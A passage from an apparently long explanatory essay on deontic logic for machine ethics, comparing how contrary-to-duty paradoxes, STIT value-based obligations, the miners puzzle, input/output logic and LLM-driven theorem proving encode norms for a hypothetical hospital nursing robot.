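Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent describe the logic as immune to Chisholm's paradox, and his four statements are indeed consistent in it. Unfortunately, rules 4 and 5 interact badly. Ross's letter shows how, with three worlds in which you mail the letter, burn it or do neither:

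1. You ought to mail the letter (premise, for all three worlds).
2. If the options are mailing and doing neither, you ought to mail it (rule 5).
3. With burning added as an option, you ought to mail it or burn it (rule 4).
4. If the options are burning and doing neither, you still ought to mail it or burn it, because burning satisfies that duty (rule 5).

By rule 2, the last duty amounts to a duty to burn the letter, so if the post office closes before you get there, you acquire an actual duty to burn it. If we swap burning the letter with doing neither, the same steps give you a duty not to burn it. A similar argument gives Jones an actual duty to tell his neighbours he is coming, alongside his duty not to. The defence of Ross's inference relied on taking the original duty to mail the letter into account, but here that duty lapses once mailing becomes impossible, while the disjunctive duty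 remains.

In *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones for contrary-to-duty obligations*, Kjos-Hanssen (2017) identified a conflict within the logic's semantics, and Carmo and Jones published a revised logic in 2022. Simply deleting rule 5 would remove support for factual detachment. If B is obligatory given A, and A is settled, rule 5 carries the duty over from all A-worlds to the ones still open, provided B is possible there. B is then an actual duty if it is also avoidable.

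### What a designer commits to

Each logic gives R2 different instructions once the drug cabinet is empty:

| Logic | Deontic detachment | Factual detachment | Should R2 record a dose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KD | Yes, from O(A → B) | Yes, from A → OB | Contradictory duties |
| E | Yes | No | Yes unconditionally, but no given that it gave none |
| Carmo and Jones (intended result) | Yes, for ideal duties | Yes, for actual duties, once the condition is settled | Ideally yes, actually no |

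The norms are the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the logic. Designers who choose a logic are therefore deciding whether a machine that has failed in one duty should act on what would have been ideal or make the best of the situation. That is a moral question, and someone who knows the ward should help answer it.

The repairs take less computing time than one might expect. Ciabattoni and colleagues proved that every formula that is not valid in E has a countermodel whose size is at most polynomial in the formula's length. Checking a proposed countermodel is therefore fast, though finding one may be slow. Rozplokhas proved that testing for theorems is co-NP-complete in all four of Åqvist's logics, just as testing for tautologies is in ordinary propositional logic. For F, the best earlier upper bound was co-NEXP, a class that allows exponentially large countermodels.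 His method also translates these problems into propositional logic, so designers can use fast existing solvers.

These results cover only formulas without "for all" and "there is". The data protection norms use "for all", and even in plain first-order logic no program can settle every question. Still, when Benzmüller and colleagues replaced KD with a first-order version of E, the contradiction in this example disappeared, as they wanted.

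Carmo and Jones's logic requires more of the designer. *Critical analysis of the Carmo-Jones system of Contrary-to-Duty obligations* (2010) counts five modal operators on top of propositional logic. The program also needs information about which alternatives are still open in each situation. R2's own cabinet may be empty when a nurse could still fetch the painkiller from the next ward. If R2 then treats the painkiller as unavailable, it will prematurely lose the actual duty to provide pain relief.

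## Can obligations be computed from values and choices?

In KD, in E and in Carmo and Jones's logic, someone has to write down at least one duty before a program can derive others. The strongest form of built-in encoding doesn't require a stated duty. The designer describes the agents, their available actions and the value of each possible outcome, and the semantics of O then determines the obligations. The hospital codes used operators from a logic of this kind, but Bringsjord and colleagues stated the robots' duties as premises instead of calculating them from values.

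### Moments, histories and choices

These logics extend STIT ("sees to it that") logic, which models time as a tree that branches only towards the future. A *moment* is a point in the tree, and a *history* is a complete path through it, representing one possible course of events.

At each moment, an agent's available actions divide the histories that pass through that moment into groups. The agent chooses a group by acting, while chance and other agents determine which history in it occurs. The agent sees to it that A if A is true in every history in the chosen group. If the nursing robot R2 gives a painkiller and the patient recovers in only some of the histories in the chosen group, R2 has seen to it that she gets the drug, but not that she recovers. The independence of agents in Murakami's axioms becomes a frame condition here, that every combination of the agents' actions contains at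 least one history.

Horty gave each history a number, its value. His rule for obligation, which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas set out in *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), has three steps:

1. Compare the agent's actions while holding fixed what everyone else does. Action K is at least as good as action L if, whatever the others do, every history that K leaves open is at least as valuable as every history that L leaves open.
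2. Discard L if K is at least as good as L but L is not at least as good as K. In that case K *dominates* L. The actions that no other action dominates are optimal.
3. The agent ought to see to it that A if A is true in every history of every optimal action.

The obligation holds when K ⊆ |A| for every optimal K, where |A| is the set of histories in which A is true.

Suppose R2 can give the painkiller or wait, while a nurse can look in on the patient or stay away. Each combination leads to one history, with these values:

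| | Nurse looks in | Nurse stays away |
|---|---|---|
| R2 gives the painkiller | 10 | 5 |
| R2 waits | 6 | 0 |

Giving the painkiller is better in both columns, so it dominates waiting. The rule compares values only within a column, so it doesn't matter that 6 is more than 5. R2 therefore ought to see to it that the patient gets the drug, and deriving this obligation doesn't require a norm about painkillers.

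The rule also implies that an agent with finitely many actions can't have a duty to see to it that A and another to see to it that ¬A, because at least one of its actions is always optimal. The agent can also do whatever it ought to do, because an optimal action guarantees it. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) derives this principle, "ought implies can", as a theorem.

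Ross's inference about the letter remains valid, as it is in E, and agents also have a duty to bring about whatever is inevitable. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) formulates stricter principles that a designer could add, such as the requirement that every obligation be possible to violate.

### Ten miners and two shafts

The miners puzzle, which the philosophers Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane discussed in 2010, shows how missing information can affect what an agent ought to do. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and nobody knows which. Floodwater is coming, and there are only enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the shaft they are in saves all ten, blocking the other saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. Most people think we ought to block neither.

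System E, which ranks worlds, gives a different answer if we rank them by lives saved. In every best world, we block the shaft where the miners are and all ten survive, so E yields a duty to block a shaft. But we can't choose a best world, since we don't know which shaft the miners are in.

Horty's rule compares actions instead, but Sun and Baniasadi, in *STIT based deontic logics for the miners puzzle*, point out that it doesn't produce the duty to block neither shaft. Blocking neither saves nine miners, while blocking A saves either ten or none, so neither action dominates the other. The same is true of the other pairs, so all three actions are optimal, and the agent ought to do only what they have in common.

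The expected-value rule replaces dominance with an average weighted by probability. If each shaft is equally likely to contain the miners, the results are:

- Block A: ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5
- Block B: ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5
- Block neither: ½ × 9 + ½ × 9 = 9

Blocking neither has the highest expected value, so the agent ought to block neither. If the probability that the miners are in A is p, blocking A has an expected value of 10p, so it becomes obligatory only when p is above 0.9.

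Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, take the probabilities from the agent's own beliefs. The agent ought to see to it that A if every action with the highest expected value guarantees A. In their example, an anaesthetist misled by a patient's chart believes his stomach is empty and gives him a drug that kills him. The logic has separate operators for what she ought to have done in fact and what she ought to have done given her beliefs, which helps in deciding whether to blame her. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) also uses expected values, for agents that learn from rewards.

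Sun and Baniasadi instead compare actions by their worst possible results. These are 0 for blocking either shaft and 9 for blocking neither, so they also get a duty to block neither. The two rules come apart if blocking neither saves only four miners:

| Rule | If blocking neither saves nine | If blocking neither saves four |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | No duty to choose any one action | No duty to choose any one action |
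| Worst case | Block neither | Block neither |
| Expected value, with equal probabilities | Block neither | Block one shaft |

A designer who picks one of these rules is therefore deciding how much risk to accept with other people's lives. Sun and Baniasadi, for example, extend their logic to compare only the most plausible worlds, which yields a duty to block A when the miners are more likely to be there. If that probability were 60%, an agent following the rule would risk all ten lives on a guess with a 40% chance of being wrong. The expected-value rule would still require the agent to block neither, because blocking A has an expected value of only 6.

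In the second part of the puzzle, it seems true that if the miners are in A we ought to block A, and that if they are in B we ought to block B. Since they are in one or the other, it seems to follow that we ought to block A or ought to block B. This argument relies on factual detachment, the inference from a conditional duty and the truth of its condition to an unconditional duty. These logics evaluate a conditional obligation by comparing only the histories where its condition holds. Given that the miners are in A, blocking A saves ten and blocking neither saves nine, so the conditional duty holds. But if we don't know where the miners are, the fact that they are in A isn't enough to make blocking A an unconditional duty.

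### Simulating each action

*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) combines the expected-value rule with a logic of knowledge to form Deontic Action Model Logic (DAML). The designer supplies a set of possible worlds, a number for how desirable each one is, and a relation specifying which worlds the agent can't tell apart. The designer also lists at least two actions, each with a precondition that specifies which worlds are compatible with that action.

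The miners puzzle has six worlds, one for each combination of a shaft (A or B) and a number of survivors (10, 9 or 0). The obligation comes from a simulation:

1. For each action, keep only the worlds that meet its precondition. Blocking A leaves the world where the miners are in A and ten survive, and the world where they are in B and none survive.
2. Average the desirability of the remaining worlds, giving each the same weight. The averages are 5 for blocking A, 5 for blocking B and 9 for blocking neither.
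3. An action is obligatory if no alternative has a higher average.

DAML's conditional formulas work differently from E's. In DAML, O(a|B) means that action a has the highest average and that B holds after a. B doesn't restrict which worlds are averaged. So if B is "the miners are in A", O(block A|B) is still false, because blocking A still averages 5. To represent someone finding out that the miners are in A, the designer has to remove the worlds where they aren't. Blocking A then scores 10, which beats 9.

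In Cignarale's other example, Alice is choosing a drug for a patient. One drug almost always works, but it does nothing for people who are allergic to it, as this patient is. An alternative works 40% of the time for everyone. Alice doesn't know about the allergy, so given what she knows, the first drug has an average value of 50 and the alternative 40, and she ought to give the first. If her colleague Bethany tells her about the allergy, the first drug's value drops to 0 and Alice ought to give the alternative.

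Cignarale concludes that Bethany ought to tell Alice, but the values alone don't support this. Telling Alice and staying silent both average 20 for Bethany, because the calculation treats both drugs as equally likely whether or not she tells. Telling ranks higher only because the formula includes the condition that Alice knows about the allergy afterwards.

DAML's obligations also differ from Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's when actions tie. If leaving both shafts open would save four miners, blocking A and blocking B tie for best at 5. DAML makes both obligatory, although there are enough sandbags for only one shaft. Cignarale regards such conflicts as normal in deontic logic and leaves their resolution to other work. Under Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's rule, the agent ought to do only what both tied actions guarantee, which is to block one shaft or the other, so a robot can comply by blocking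 either.

The paper offers proofs that DAML's axiom system is sound, meaning that it yields only valid formulas, and complete, meaning that it yields all of them. The proofs translate every formula containing O into one without it, then use an existing completeness result for the underlying logic. But one of the translation axioms is wrong as printed. It implies that if an action can be carried out and isn't obligatory with the result B, then it is obligatory with the result ¬B. This fails in the paper's own example, where blocking shaft A isn't obligatory with any result because its average is too low. Requiring the action to have the highest average repairs the axiom, but someone would have to redo the proofs with the corrected version.

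### The norms are in the numbers

None of these models contains a formula that states a duty, but the values serve much the same purpose. In the miners puzzle, the designer decided that a world's value is the number of survivors. If the designer keeps the same shafts, actions and probabilities but gives 1 to worlds where everyone survives and 0 to all others, blocking A and blocking B average ½ each and blocking neither averages 0, so the agent ought to block a shaft.

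Dominance and worst-case comparisons depend only on how outcomes are ranked. The expected-value rule also depends on how much better one outcome is than another. For example, changing the value of nine survivors from 9 to 4 leaves the ranking unchanged but reverses the expected-value verdict. A designer who uses this rule therefore has to choose specific values, which can be harder to defend than a rule such as "relieve pain promptly".

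The designer also needs a value for every history, and ten successive decisions between two actions produce at least 1,024 histories. Nobody will score them all by hand, so the designer needs a general formula for value. Choosing what goes into that formula (lives, pain, money, broken promises) is a moral decision, just as writing a list of duties is.

The designer can use the logic to examine this decision. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that when engineers put ethics into a controller as costs and weights, they generally cannot say in plain terms what a particular choice implies. With Horty's logic, they can work out which obligations the values produce. A hospital that disliked those obligations could then revise the values.

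### Must the designer be a consequentialist?

Calculating duties from values looks like consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its consequences are, and it has the same familiar drawback. Suppose a robot can save five patients only by killing a sixth, and the value of a history is the number of survivors. Killing scores 5 and refraining scores 1, so by this calculation the robot ought to kill.

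A designer who rejects this can change the values. A history includes the robot's own acts, so the designer can subtract a penalty from a history's value whenever the robot kills someone in it. Any penalty above 4 makes refraining obligatory in this case. But killing would still be obligatory if it saved enough lives. With a penalty of 100, for example, the robot ought to kill one person to save 102. Horty's models don't allow an infinite penalty, because their values are real numbers. Even if they did, an expected-value rule would forbid any action with any chance of killing someone, which would rule out most surgery.

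It also matters whose killings incur the penalty. In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's version, all agents share one value for each history. Suppose a robot can stop someone else from committing two murders by killing one innocent person. A shared penalty for killing applies twice if the robot refrains and once if it kills, so the robot ought to kill. A rule against killing normally forbids this. To represent such a rule, the designer needs separate values for each agent that penalize only that agent's own killings. Whether the result still counts as consequentialism is partly a matter of definition.

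The alternative is to drop the numbers and label the acceptable actions directly. Lyon and van Berkel's models mark certain worlds as ideal for each agent, and if one world in a choice is ideal, so is every other world in that choice. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, label at least one of each agent's actions as allowed at every stage. A designer can then withhold the label from killing one person to save five, regardless of the number of lives saved.

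Labels can also represent rules that exist by convention. In Lyon and van Berkel's example, Jade and Kai are cycling towards each other, and they avoid a collision if both keep left or both keep right. If only avoiding a collision has value, neither option dominates the other for Jade, because the better one depends on what Kai does. The duty to keep left comes from traffic law, and the model represents this law by labelling that choice.

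Van Berkel and Lyon had earlier shown that Horty's models can be converted into equivalent models with labels, so someone can accept the theorems of Horty's logic without being a consequentialist. The consequentialist step, if there is one, is calculating the optimal actions from the value of their results. But a designer who labels actions directly is still writing norms, in the model instead of in formulas.

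Baniasadi, Parent and colleagues set out to combine a value-based operator with one based on directly designated choices in *A Model for Regulating of Ethical Preferences in Machine Ethics*. One simple combination would be to remove the forbidden actions and then pick the most valuable of the rest. That still requires a list of forbidden actions, and a further rule for cases where every available action is forbidden.

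### What a program can decide

When the model is complete and small, finding an agent's obligations takes little computation. The miners puzzle, for example, requires three averages. Finding out what follows from a partial description is harder, because the program has to consider every model that fits it.

Murakami's proof that Horty's logic is decidable didn't come with a practical method for producing derivations. Lyon and van Berkel provide a proof-search algorithm that always stops. It detects when the search starts to repeat itself, and it returns a countermodel if there is no proof. They use it to check whether an agent has a certain duty, whether a planned choice complies with the agent's duties, and whether the agent can still fulfil all of them together. In each case, an overseer gets a proof or a countermodel to inspect as well as a yes or no.

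The algorithm's models contain labels instead of values, so it doesn't calculate duties from numbers. It also can't handle a duty with a deadline, because it covers only a single moment. Rong and Ding's logic adds operators for "next" and "until", and they prove that it is sound, complete and decidable. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen report the same three properties for their belief-based logic.

A decidable logic can still be slow to compute with. Lyon and van Berkel report that STIT logic, even without obligations, is NP-complete for one agent but NEXPTIME-complete for several, a class that allows exponentially large models. Rong and Ding cite a result that a related logic with time is 2-EXPTIME-complete, so its worst-case running time can be doubly exponential. When a STIT logic includes operators for what groups bring about together, no program can settle every question if there are three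 or more agents. Sun and Baniasadi dropped group operators from their second logic partly because such logics have no finite set of axioms.

Lyon and van Berkel accept that logical methods like theirs may not suit decisions a machine must make quickly. A hospital could run the slow proofs before deployment and have R2 compare only the values of a few actions on the ward. R2 would then depend on someone having listed the right actions and assigned sensible values to their outcomes.

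## Is there a real difference between an axiom and built-in structure?

The systems described so far encode norms as premises, as rules for O, and as values or labels in a model. Logicians can often convert one of these forms into another, which casts doubt on the line between axiomatic and built-in encodings. In KD, for example, the inference "you must submit the assignment, so you may submit it" follows either from axiom D or from *seriality*, the frame condition that every world has at least one world acceptable from it. If D and seriality are one principle in two notations, "built-in" may only mean that the principle is written as a frame condition instead of an axiom.

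### One principle, two notations

A frame is a set of worlds with a relation of acceptability between them, without any assignment of truth values to sentences. D can't fail on a serial frame, as the assignment example showed. On any other frame, there is a world from which no world is acceptable. Every obligation is true at that world and every permission is false, so D fails there. D therefore holds on exactly the serial frames.

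*Systematic Verification of the Modal Logic Cube in Isabelle/HOL* (2015) links a family of modal axioms to conditions on the relation in this way. It then compares the logics by reasoning only about the relation and applies the results to the axioms.

Axioms and structural properties correspond less neatly for conditional duties. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) examines a rule on which B is obligatory given A if there is a world where both are true and every A-world at least as good as it is also a B-world. If every pair of worlds can be compared, this rule yields a conditional version of D. Without that requirement, someone whose only options are two careers that can't be compared would have a duty to choose each of them. Another axiom requires "at least as good as" to be transitive, and two more require both transitivity and comparability. A designer who dropped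 transitivity to remove one of these last three axioms would therefore lose the other two as well.

### KD as first-order logic

KD can also do without special operators. Let R(w, v) mean that world v is acceptable from world w, and let Submit(v) mean that you submit the assignment in v. "OA is true at w" then becomes "A holds at every v with R(w, v)", and the assignment argument runs in ordinary first-order logic:

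1. ∀v (R(w, v) → Submit(v)) (premise, Os at world w)
2. ∀x ∃v R(x, v) (added axiom, seriality)
3. R(w, u) (line 2, with u naming one such world)
4. Submit(u) (lines 1 and 3)
5. ∃v (R(w, v) ∧ Submit(v)) (lines 3 and 4, Ps at w)

Line 2 is the only axiom the translation needs. K follows from the translation itself, because if A → B and A both hold at every acceptable world, so does B. Necessitation follows too, because whatever holds at all worlds holds at the acceptable ones. So KD amounts to first-order logic plus one axiom on R, which looks like an axiomatic encoding.

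Still, this axiom differs from the one in the earlier first-order version, which stated that whatever is obliged is permitted. Line 2 doesn't mention obligation or permission. The two are linked because both are defined in terms of R.

In LogiKEy, Benzmüller and colleagues carry out this translation inside higher-order logic. Farjami and colleagues take the same approach, so even their "logic-internal" proofs run in a higher-order logic prover.

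The Isabelle version of Carmo and Jones's logic illustrates the sceptic's point especially well, because it gives the prover a list of axioms that a logician would describe as the logic's semantics. Benzmüller and colleagues list eight formulas under the keyword "axiomatization". Three concern a world's alternatives: every world has at least one actual alternative, all actual alternatives are also potential ones, and every world is a potential alternative to itself. The other five are the rules for *ob*, the function that specifies what is obligatory in each context. They prove that a formula is valid in Carmo and Jones's logic exactly when its translation follows from these eight in higher-order logic.

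### Obligation as avoiding a violation

In the 1950s Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger independently defined obligation in terms of necessity. Kanger's version was circulating as a typescript by 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*. In Anderson's version, □A means "necessarily A", the constant V means "a violation occurs", and OA is short for □(¬A → V). A is therefore obligatory when not-A necessarily involves a violation. The only special axiom is ¬□V, meaning that a violation isn't inevitable.

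D is then a theorem. Suppose A and ¬A were both obligatory:

1. □(¬A → V) (OA)
2. □(A → V) (O¬A)
3. □V (lines 1 and 2, since either A or ¬A is true)

Line 3 contradicts the axiom, so if A is obligatory, ¬A isn't.

Anderson's definition can also add principles to KD. Suppose the designer accepts the axiom that whatever is necessary is true. Then if A is obligatory, ¬A → V holds, so a violation occurs whenever A is obligatory and doesn't happen. This is provable without premises, so it is necessary, and by Anderson's definition O(OA → A) follows, meaning that obligations ought to be met. KD doesn't contain this principle, so the axiom has created a new obligation even though it mentions only necessity.

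Anderson's definition may not eliminate normative vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it looks circular if V means that someone has violated an obligation. Anderson originally read V as something like liability to a sanction, which avoids the circle but fits badly with duties that nobody has a right to enforce by punishment. *Andersonian Deontic Logic, Propositional Quantification, and Mally* (Lokhorst 2006) studies systems that instead define OA as "e implies A", where e stands for "the good thing". On either version, a designer who wants to forbid killing still has to add a premise, such as □(k → V).

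### A relation that changes with each action

In *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026) go further and put particular duties into the acceptability relation. The situation calculus is a mostly first-order language for reasoning about how actions change the world, in which a situation is a sequence of actions. With legal contracts in mind, the researchers add a predicate O(s′, s) for "s′ is acceptable from s" and define an obligation as something true in every situation acceptable from the current one.

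An axiom specifies how each action changes the relation. In one example, an agent who unlocks a door acquires a duty to lock it, because the axiom keeps only the alternatives in which the door is locked. Locking the door ends this duty but creates a new duty to notify a manager.

Seriality is an axiom about the initial situations here, and the paper's proof that it carries over to later ones omits the condition that some action can fulfil each new duty. A new duty removes every alternative that doesn't fulfil it, so an impossible duty would leave no alternatives and make everything obligatory. The designer has to rule out such duties separately.

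In this system, the relation that gives "obligatory" its meaning includes a rule about a single door. If a rule that specific can be part of the relation, probably any rule can.

### Laws survive substitution, norms don't

If "built into the logic" means "a law of the logic", though, there is a limit. A logical law remains a law when we replace one of its letters throughout with any formula. D, for example, holds for submitting an assignment, for killing, and for "it is raining or it isn't".

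Suppose a designer tries to make "killing is forbidden" a law of KD by adding O¬k. Nothing in the logic ties the letter k to killing, so the law has to hold whatever k stands for, including a tautology ⊤:

1. O¬⊤ (the new law, with ⊤ for k)
2. O⊤ (necessitation)
3. P⊤ (line 2 and D)
4. ¬O¬⊤ (line 3 and the definition of P)

By line 1 a contradiction is obligatory, and by line 4 it is not. Other simple verdicts fail in the same way. Ok can't be a law, because k could be a contradiction. Pk also fails when k is a contradiction, because it then amounts to ¬O⊤, and ¬Ok fails when k is a tautology. A law also can't lead from an arbitrary fact to an arbitrary duty, as r → Oh would, because r could be a tautology and h a contradiction.

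Laws of this kind can relate obligations to one another, but they can't determine which acts are wrong. That information has to come from elsewhere, such as premises or the values in Horty's models. Horty's laws hold for every way of assigning values, so they don't imply that relieving pain is better than causing it.

Even so, the line between form and content isn't perfectly clean. O(OA → A) holds whatever sentence is substituted for A, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as substantive because it makes something obligatory that could have been false, though it doesn't specify what a robot's obligations are.

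### From facts to duties

The substitution argument is closely related to Hume's law, the claim that nobody can validly derive an "ought" from an "is". Arthur Prior challenged it with an argument that applies to the hospital example. Let p be "the patient is in pain" and Ok be "you ought to kill her". From p alone, p ∨ Ok follows. If this disjunction counts as a moral statement, a moral conclusion follows from a factual premise. If it doesn't, the non-moral statements p ∨ Ok and ¬p together imply Ok, which is moral.

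*The is-ought gap and the substitution criterion* discusses a reply that the philosophers Charles Pigden and Gerhard Schurz base on substitution. The step from p to p ∨ Ok would still be valid if we replaced k with anything else, so its validity doesn't depend on what the duty is. In the other argument, the duty was already in a premise.

Pigden thinks the result is true but not very exciting. In *On the Triviality of Hume's Law*, he treats it as an instance of a general fact about valid arguments, that "you don't get out what you haven't put in". His argument assumes that "ought" is not part of the logical vocabulary. Schurz proved a related result without that assumption. Schurz's result matters more to a designer because it applies even when O is built into the logic. No significant duty follows from facts about the ward unless the designer also supplies a moral premise.

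A designer can get around the substitution argument by adding a constant for killing and a law that forbids it, much as Kalala and colleagues write a rule about locking doors into their relation. This works because substitution applies only to letters, and a constant, like V in Anderson's system, has a fixed role. The argument therefore separates laws from norms only once someone has decided which words belong to the logic. But a logic with its own constant for killing is already partly a theory of killing, and the prohibition remains a moral assumption even if we call that theory a logic.

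### True here or true everywhere

In a logic with possible worlds, a premise may hold at one world, usually the actual one, or at every world. It is easy to choose the wrong one. In the Isabelle files, for example, brackets around a formula turn it into the claim that the formula is true at all worlds.

If A is true at every world, it is true at every acceptable world, so necessitation gives OA. In KD, a designer who assumes at every world that the patient is in pain therefore makes the patient's pain obligatory. Assuming at every world that Jones stays at home is worse, because it contradicts his duty to go, which requires worlds where he goes. Carmo and Jones's logic avoids the first problem by requiring that anything obligatory be false in some alternative, but it doesn't avoid the second. So the designer should assume the facts of a case only at the actual world.

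General truths should usually hold at every world. Suppose that ending a patient's life support would kill her (t → d) and that her death ought not to happen (O¬d). If t → d holds only at the actual world, it doesn't follow that her life support ought not to be ended (O¬t), because ending it might not kill her in the acceptable worlds. If t → d holds at every world, necessitation gives O(t → d), and O¬t follows.

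It can make sense to treat a norm as holding only at the actual world or at every world. A duty that arises from a promise may hold only at the actual world, since in some acceptable worlds you never made the promise. If Oh (helping is obligatory) holds at every world, necessitation adds OOh (it ought to be obligatory to help). Such a norm behaves much like a law of the logic, except that you can't replace h with an arbitrary formula.

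| | Does necessitation apply? | Does substitution apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Premise at one world | No | No |
| Premise at every world | Yes | No |
| Law of the logic | Yes | Yes |

The difference between an axiom and built-in structure is partly one of degree. Someone who writes down a norm has to decide how widely it applies, and calling it an axiom doesn't determine this.

### Norms as rules outside the logic

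Both encodings treat norms as formulas that can be true or false, which Jørgensen's dilemma calls into question. Reading OA ("A is obligatory") as a report about norms avoids the difficulty, just as a passer-by who tells a driver "You may park here" is reporting a rule. But *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2017) objects that most presentations of deontic logic ignore the distinction between norms and reports, and evaluate the norms themselves as true or false. Some philosophers doubt that a sentence must be only one or the other, since an official who grants permission by saying "You may park here" may also make that sentence true.

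David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre avoided the problem in 2000 with input/output logic, which keeps norms outside the logic. A norm is an ordered pair (a, x), read "given a, x is obligatory". The pair is a rule for getting from a situation to an obligation, so it has no truth value, though the claim that a set of norms yields x in a given situation does. *Subordination Algebras as Semantic Environment of Input/Output Logic* (2022) defines an input/output logic as an ordinary logic together with a set N of such pairs.

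The simplest version has three steps:

1. Work out everything that follows logically from the facts.
2. For each norm (a, x) where a is among the results, collect x.
3. Work out everything that follows logically from the collected obligations.

The output for facts A is Cn(N(Cn(A))), where Cn(X) is the set of consequences of X and N(X) is the set of obligations that the norms attach to formulas in X.

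The nursing robot R2 shows what this leaves open. Its norms are (pain, give), (give, record) and (¬give, ¬record), so it should record a dose only if it gives one. The patient is in pain and the drug cabinet is empty, so the facts are "pain" and "¬give". The simplest version outputs "give" and "¬record", so R2 ought to give the drug without recording it. Another version feeds outputs back in as inputs, which amounts to deontic detachment. "Give" then triggers the duty to record, which contradicts "¬record".

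Steen (2025), in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, describes constrained versions, which guarantee that the output is consistent with conditions the designer sets. A standard method is to keep as many norms as possible without breaking the conditions. If the condition is that the output must fit the facts, R2 has to set aside the norm to give the drug, since it can't give one:

| Version | What R2 ought to do |
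|---|---|
| Simplest | Give the drug and record no dose |
| Outputs become inputs | Contradictory duties |
| Outputs become inputs, but must fit the facts | Record no dose |

Only the last row is sensible advice about the chart, but it no longer shows R2's failure to relieve the pain. An overseer who wants to know about that failure would also have to run the unconstrained version.

Input/output logic is a third option, since the norms are neither premises nor laws. But it still has built-in inferences, and the choice of output operation now determines them, as the choice of logic did before. Makinson and van der Torre's options combine into eight operations. *Obligations and permissions on selfextensional logics* (2024) associates such operations with rules for deriving new norms from old ones. One of these rules lets a reasoner weaken a norm's obligation, so Ross's puzzle about the letter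 arises again.

The separation is still useful. It lets us consistently describe a set of norms that contains both (a, x) and (a, ¬x), which Alchourrón wanted and KD couldn't provide. Steen also translates input/output reasoning into SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of truth values makes a propositional formula true, so that fast existing solvers can carry it out.

### Why it still matters where a principle goes

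A designer can therefore express a single principle as an axiom, a frame condition, a definition or an output operation. The choice still affects how people build and maintain the system.

Laws that hold under every substitution are easy to reuse. A hospital and a bank can both use KD unchanged, but the bank has no use for the hospital's norms about pain relief. Benzmüller and colleagues provide a library of encoded logics for this reason. They report that students from bachelor's to doctoral level have worked with the approach.

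Building a principle in also makes it easier to miss. LogiKEy can hide the definitions of the operators, so the user writes short formulas with O and never sees R. This is convenient, but an ethicist reviewing a hospital's norms might want to know why the system treats conflicting duties as a contradiction. D doesn't appear in the domain theory, so the ethicist would also need to review the file that defines the logic.

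Changing the logic affects more than changing a premise does. If the hospital deletes a norm about painkillers, only the verdicts that depend on it can change. If someone deletes the fifth rule for *ob*, duties may change in every application that uses the file. LogiKEy makes it practical to try such changes and test their effects, but each application needs its own tests.

The form of a principle also affects how hard proofs are to find. Farjami and colleagues found that solving times differed between their encodings. The translations of simple modal formulas fall into a part of first-order logic called the guarded fragment, for which a program can always determine whether a formula is valid. A designer who writes arbitrary first-order axioms has no such guarantee. A richer logic can also cause practical difficulties. For some theorems of Carmo and Jones's logic, automated provers found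 proofs that Isabelle's own tools were too weak to reconstruct.

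## Which encoding works better when language models write the formulas?

In the hospital example, people wrote every formula by hand. A language model can now do much of that work by translating English into logic, while a theorem prover checks what follows. The designer then needs a logic that the model can write well and that supports suitable inferences. Farjami and colleagues seem to have made the only direct comparison of the two encodings in this setting. Their system found many more proofs with logics that have norms built in than with first-order logic, but the logics also differed in ways unrelated to whether norms were built in or added as axioms.

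### From English to a proof

Each test case has a premise that describes a situation, a hypothesis, and an explanation of why the hypothesis follows. The system processes a case in four steps:

1. A language model translates all three texts into formulas of the chosen logic and sketches a proof.
2. The system checks the syntax and looks for a contradiction among the premises, since a contradiction would make every hypothesis provable.
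3. Isabelle/HOL tries to prove the hypothesis from the premise and the explanation.
4. If no proof turns up, the language model receives the failed step and revises the explanation. It gets up to three revisions.

The system extends Faithful-Refiner, an earlier program by Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025) that always used first-order logic. Their paper, *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, shows why revision is necessary with an example about a man and a woman on a park bench. The hypothesis is that there are people outside, and the explanation is that the pair are at the park. The proof fails because no formula connects being at a park with being outside. Knowing which step failed helps the model find the missing sentence.

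Farjami and colleagues tested four logics: first-order logic, KD, a preference-based dyadic logic built on system E, and Carmo and Jones's logic. They used two language models, GPT-4o and one they call DeepSeek-V1.

They also wrote a new dataset, Bioethical Explanations and Normative Reasoning (BENR), with 103 cases. Of these, 47 involve reasoning typical of bioethics. Some require only the step from a general principle to a reason for acting, while others involve conflicts between reasons, and 13 concern euthanasia. The other 56 cases cover more general reasoning:

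- Five need only classical logic.
- Ten depend on recognising that two expressions mean the same, such as "killing is wrong" and "one shall not kill".
- Seventeen need a default assumption, such as that one should not do what is bad.
- Twenty-four concern links between terms like "obligatory" and "permitted", including factual and deontic detachment.

The researchers make no claim that the hypotheses are morally correct. They test whether a system can explain a given verdict.

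### A confused patient refuses treatment

In one case, a patient severely confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The premise also includes the principles that you should respect others' autonomy and that promoting others' wellbeing is good. The hypothesis is that you ought to give the treatment.

According to the explanation, a refusal is normally a reason not to treat, and the life-saving benefit is a reason to treat. But this patient wasn't competent to decide, so the refusal doesn't express an autonomous choice and only the reason to treat remains. Philosophers call this an *undercut*, because the patient's confusion stops the refusal from counting as a reason at all.

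None of the four logics has an operator for "is a reason for", so the language model had to express it another way. In first-order logic it used a predicate. In KD it used a single letter for the whole claim that the benefit is a reason to treat. In the preference-based logic it first used a conditional obligation, then replaced it with a letter during revision. All three versions lose the connection between having a reason to treat and being obliged to treat, and the system found no proof with any of them.

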